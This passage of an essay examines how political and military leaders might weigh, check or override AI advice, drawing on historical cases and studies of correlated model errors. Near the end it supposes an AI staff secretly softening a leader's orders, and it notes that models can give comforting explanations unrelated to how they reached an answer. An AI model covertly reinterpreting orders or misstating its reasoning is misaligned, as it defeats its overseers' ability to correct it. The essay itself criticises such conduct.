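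They propose such a study, in which researchers would run a single model a few hundred times and vary the goals and the format of the moves separately. Repetition alone would not be enough, because a thousand runs of one biased model would only measure its bias more precisely. They also want to know when a model reasons about a situation and when it repeats its training data. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

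## What the historical cases imply for leaders contesting AI advice

Writers on military AI disagree about whether leaders would still dare to overrule a model's advice, and about what would justify trusting it. Several serve in the American military or teach its officers, and they rely more on analogies than on experiments.

### Would leaders still dare to refuse?

Politicians have found military advice fairly easy to reject because much of it is opinion. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld and his deputy dismissed the figure. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects advice backed by software with a good record of prediction to be much harder to dismiss. Leaders would keep the legal right to overrule it, but most would quietly defer because they would gain little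 by overruling it and would take the blame if they were wrong. Cohen's unequal dialogue would then be replaced by something close to Huntington's objective control, without anyone choosing it.

The problem with this forecast is that people often overrule accurate software. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a study of radiologists who knew that an AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that diseases it rated 70 per cent likely were present about 70 per cent of the time. Many still replaced its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

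There is some evidence, however, that people follow algorithms partly to avoid blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which American judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who followed the algorithm risked less blame if the decision went wrong. If that is the reason, leaders will defer most when they expect the recommendation to become public.

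Echevarria also foresees politicians buying their own analytics to challenge those the generals use. A leader would then choose between two programs, and the companies that sold them would have some influence over the argument.

### Agreement between machines

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect AI to propose strategies that commanders cannot understand. They compare this to Ulysses Grant's decision in the American Civil War to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless, but it worked. They think asking the AI for an explanation would not help much, because it can give a comforting one that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

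One proposal is to adopt a rule from the artillery, which fires only when independent calculations of the aim match. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem, and an answer would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, people would investigate why.

Checking one AI's advice against another's works only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each get 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and both be wrong on about one of those. If they share six of their ten errors, they will agree on 92 and both be wrong on six of those.

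Existing models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. However, a majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

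The same problem appears in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Spiro measures every model's error on a question against the same outcome, which by itself produces some correlation.

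Hill and Blair's idea could still work if armies measured the models' independence instead of assuming it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. Across four pairs of models, that share ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. An army could choose pairs with a low share, though models that rarely make the same mistakes on exam questions might still misjudge an enemy's intentions in the same way.

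A harder problem is that two campaign plans seldom match the way two gun settings do. Sherman, an independent adviser, disagreed with Grant, so the rule would have sent Grant's plan back for review, even though the paper uses it as an example of a brilliant plan.

### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, divide a decision differently, into prediction and judgment. Prediction fills in missing information, such as where the enemy's reserves are. Judgment settles what outcomes are worth, such as how many deaths a bridge would justify. They argue that machine learning makes judgment more valuable by making prediction easier, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they expected machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals clear, as in logistics, and people to keep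 the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and goals disputed. Brenner (2026) reaches a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expecting AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to be reliable for judgment.

This resembles Huntington's division between means and ends, with software taking over part of the officer's responsibility for means, and the line is just as hard to draw. A recommendation to strike depends on a judgment about how many deaths the target is worth. GPT-4o mini gave civilian casualties little weight in Chupilkin's invasion test, though he had not told it to. A leader who accepts such a recommendation without questioning it accepts the model's judgment about acceptable deaths as well as its prediction.

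Politicians also contribute predictions. When Bethmann Hollweg argued with the German admirals about submarine warfare, his best point was his prediction that the United States would enter the war. In an article from Georgia Tech, Lindsay asks when people will automate judgment and whether parts of it will be hard to automate. Until that is clearer, a leader can at least ask for the probabilities separately from the recommendation, and then ask how much weight each outcome was given in reaching it.

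### Plausible plans and plans that nobody can check

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US forces in Japan, used language models there, including Claude through Maven. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that these models quickly produce tidy, balanced plans that give every objective some weight and put none clearly first. A commander can approve such a plan without noticing that nobody has decided what to give up. In April 1940, a model could have written the War Cabinet a plan of this kind for taking both Narvik and Trondheim. Denzel recommends that staff use AI to produce several competing versions of the problem and show the commander where each one fails.

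His own example shows a weakness in this. The headquarters in Japan had military, diplomatic and policy roles, and every version the models produced put one role above the others and failed somewhere. The planners finally advised their commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. That may well have been right, but it is hard to distinguish from the unranked plan that Denzel warns about.

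Competing versions can also omit the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a 2025 exercise in which student army strategists drafted an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model they were using mentioned Taiwan.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) discusses advice about the future. An officer can in principle check a picture to see whether software has correctly identified a tank, but nobody can check a plan beforehand. The plan's result may also mislead people, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a chance pattern. Like Kahn and colleagues, Pfaff warns that a reliable system can make people careless.

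He proposes judging how well the people and software together fit their surroundings. The combined system should show the relevant facts clearly, produce plausible explanations of what the enemy is doing, and revise them as reports come in. Pfaff (2026), a longer treatment in *Fighting with Data*, adds that officers who trust a model because it agrees with their experience may only be reinforcing their biases.

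Pfaff gives up on reliability too quickly. Nobody can score a single plan, but people can score the dozens of smaller forecasts it depends on, as Spiro did with hundreds of political and economic questions. The promise to supply Stalingrad by air was a forecast in tons per day, and it was plainly failing within a week of the first flights. Fit, too, can only be judged over repeated decisions. Pfaff writes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but after losing the army group at Kiev, Stalin could not try again with the same men.

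### How good an override has to be

Suppose a model gives a leader 100 recommendations between two options, such as strike or wait, and 90 of them are right. If the leader overrides ten recommendations, six of which were wrong, the number of right decisions rises to 92, because the overrides correct six errors and introduce four. If the leader overrides 20 to correct the same six errors, the overrides also reverse 14 good recommendations, and the number of right decisions falls to 82.

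Overriding AI advice increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. The standard is demanding when the advice is right nine times in ten, because a leader who overrode recommendations at random would be right only one time in ten. To meet it, the leader needs evidence at least nine times as likely to turn up when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A school's website giving the address of a supposed naval building would be strong enough, but vague unease seldom is.

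Doctors often fall short of it. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, twelve radiologists reading knee scans stuck with their own answer over a simulated AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46 per cent). Their final accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the AI alone. In another, 21 endoscopists examining bowel lesions stuck with their own answer over the AI's 1,205 times and were right 79 per cent of the time. Their final accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for their first answers and 73 per cent for the AI alone.

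The doctors beat both the AI and their own first answers in only three of the seven studies. Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in each of the other four, doctors rejected good advice far more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This suggests a different fault from the "dominance trap" that the researchers blame, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

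Some people do override algorithms well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's estimate of who would miss court or reoffend. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health. A head of government may also have information that a model lacks, such as what an ally said in private, and that is a better reason to overrule it than experience or confidence.

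So far the example has treated all mistakes as equally bad. *Decision curve analysis*, a method from medicine, gives worse mistakes more weight. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20 per cent, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The table weights overrides in the same way, counting the lesser mistake as one unit of harm and the worse one as five.

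| | Right decisions | Harm if accepting bad advice is five times worse | Harm if rejecting good advice is five times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 100 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Override 10, six of them rightly | 92 | 24 | 24 |
| Override 20, six of them rightly | 82 | 34 | 74 |

When accepting bad advice is the worse mistake, the leader who overrides the software 20 times makes more errors than it does but causes less harm than a leader who accepts everything. Overriding is then the better choice whenever the chance that the advice is wrong is above one in six. When rejecting good advice is the worse mistake, that chance has to be above five in six, and even the leader who gets 92 decisions right would have done less harm by accepting everything.

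Whether it is worse to wrongly accept advice or wrongly refuse it often depends on which mistake the leader can undo. Kennedy could still have bombed Cuba later, but Stalin could not get his armies out of Kiev once the Germans had encircled them. A leader therefore usually needs less evidence to refuse an immediate attack than to refuse an immediate retreat. This does not hold when waiting lets the enemy bring up guns or missiles, as North Vietnam did.

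A staff could estimate these numbers for target lists because the lists contain thousands of similar recommendations. But a prime minister might face only three or four comparable decisions in a whole war, and would have to guess the numbers.

### Old mistakes with a new adviser

Churchill exhausted Dill, and Stalin made Shaposhnikov fear for his career, but a leader can question an AI model all night without either effect. However, consulting a hundred copies of one model is like consulting a single adviser, because the copies share the same errors. Kim and colleagues cite research on computer code in which changing a model's settings did little to vary its answers. Churchill's planners and Chiefs, by contrast, noticed different faults in his Norwegian scheme.

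In January 1915 ministers took Fisher's silence for agreement. When a model doesn't mention a danger, people may similarly make the wrong assumption that it checked and found none. Etiquette didn't restrict the model's answers in the Taiwan exercise, so anyone could have asked it directly what the plan left out. But someone has to think of asking, and another person is more likely to notice a gap than another copy of the model.

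Leaders can get that second view by having people judge before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested this on ten datasets. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, mainly because people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. However, people given advice were better at rejecting wrong answers. That mattered little when the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and all errors counted equally, but it could matter more when one wrong strike might kill a hundred children.

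Judging separately also prevents the first answer from anchoring everyone's thinking. In another war game that Wilcox and Metcalf observed, a team adopted a model's first plan. Half an hour later, the team realised it lacked the resources to carry out the plan, and one member replied, "The machine said it was okay."

Hitler's halt order applied one rule to quiet sectors and collapsing ones alike. An instruction to always follow an AI system, or never to, would also ignore differences between situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that when leaders can define the conditions for an action in advance, machines can apply a single judgment to many cases, which tempts leaders to centralise. The machines would apply a bad rule just as widely. A staff can test the rule on thousands of imaginary cases before issuing it, which nobody could do in December 1941. But if the same model invents the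 cases, they may leave out situations it handles badly.

The ministers who ran the Norway campaign changed objectives faster than ships could unload. Slow staff work used to discourage some changes and, as Denzel notes, made planners dwell on hard questions. A model can write a new plan in minutes and will do so however often ministers change the objective, but the ships will unload no faster. The model could also estimate the delay and disruption each change would cause, and ministers could be required to see that estimate before they decide.

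Slow approval helped North Vietnamese missile crews predict Johnson's raids, and it deprived Kirponos of his last chance of an orderly retreat. AI makes any human approval slower by comparison. Hill and Blair fear that people will either approve everything automatically or slow the system to human speed. The strike on the school at Minab suggests that the first danger is real. Churchill's single limit on French civilian deaths is a better example to follow, and software could keep the running total. But if a model underestimates deaths, it will probably do so on strike after strike, whereas the errors of a dozen analysts might partly cancel out.

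Hitler treated the survival of his armies before Moscow as proof that refusing retreats worked. The weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made a smaller version of this mistake. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. A leader who once caught a model in a bad error might likewise start rejecting good advice.

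This is easier to guard against with a model than with a general. The staff can record every recommendation, including the ones the leader accepted, and later put the same question to the same version with one fact changed, which nobody could do with Manstein. The record may not hold for the next version. But because all copies of a model share the same faults, properly investigating one justified override can improve the advice every commander receives.

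### Softening a bad order

If Stahel is right about the winter of 1941, the German army before Moscow survived partly because officers bent Hitler's order to suit local conditions. An AI staff that turned a leader's order into instructions for each unit might remove that leeway by passing the order on literally. It might also soften the order, since language models have to interpret what people tell them. Which of these it did would depend largely on how its makers had trained it.

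Commanders have good reason to soften orders, because no distant headquarters can allow for every road and river. But a commander who softens an order can endanger his neighbour, as Guderian's withdrawal endangered the Fourth Army. An AI staff that secretly softened orders would be more dangerous, because copies of one model would probably reinterpret an order the same way along the whole front, and a leader could not find and dismiss the officer responsible.

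An AI staff should therefore object openly. If an order will probably lose a division, the staff should tell the leader so, propose a change, and then pass on whatever the leader decides, with the objection attached. Officers on the spot should keep the authority to depart from the order, as Auftragstaktik allowed, and should report it when they do.

An AI staff should refuse unlawful orders as openly as an officer should. German officers are a poor model, since Guderian and Hoepner disobeyed Hitler's orders not to retreat but carried out the Commissar Order.
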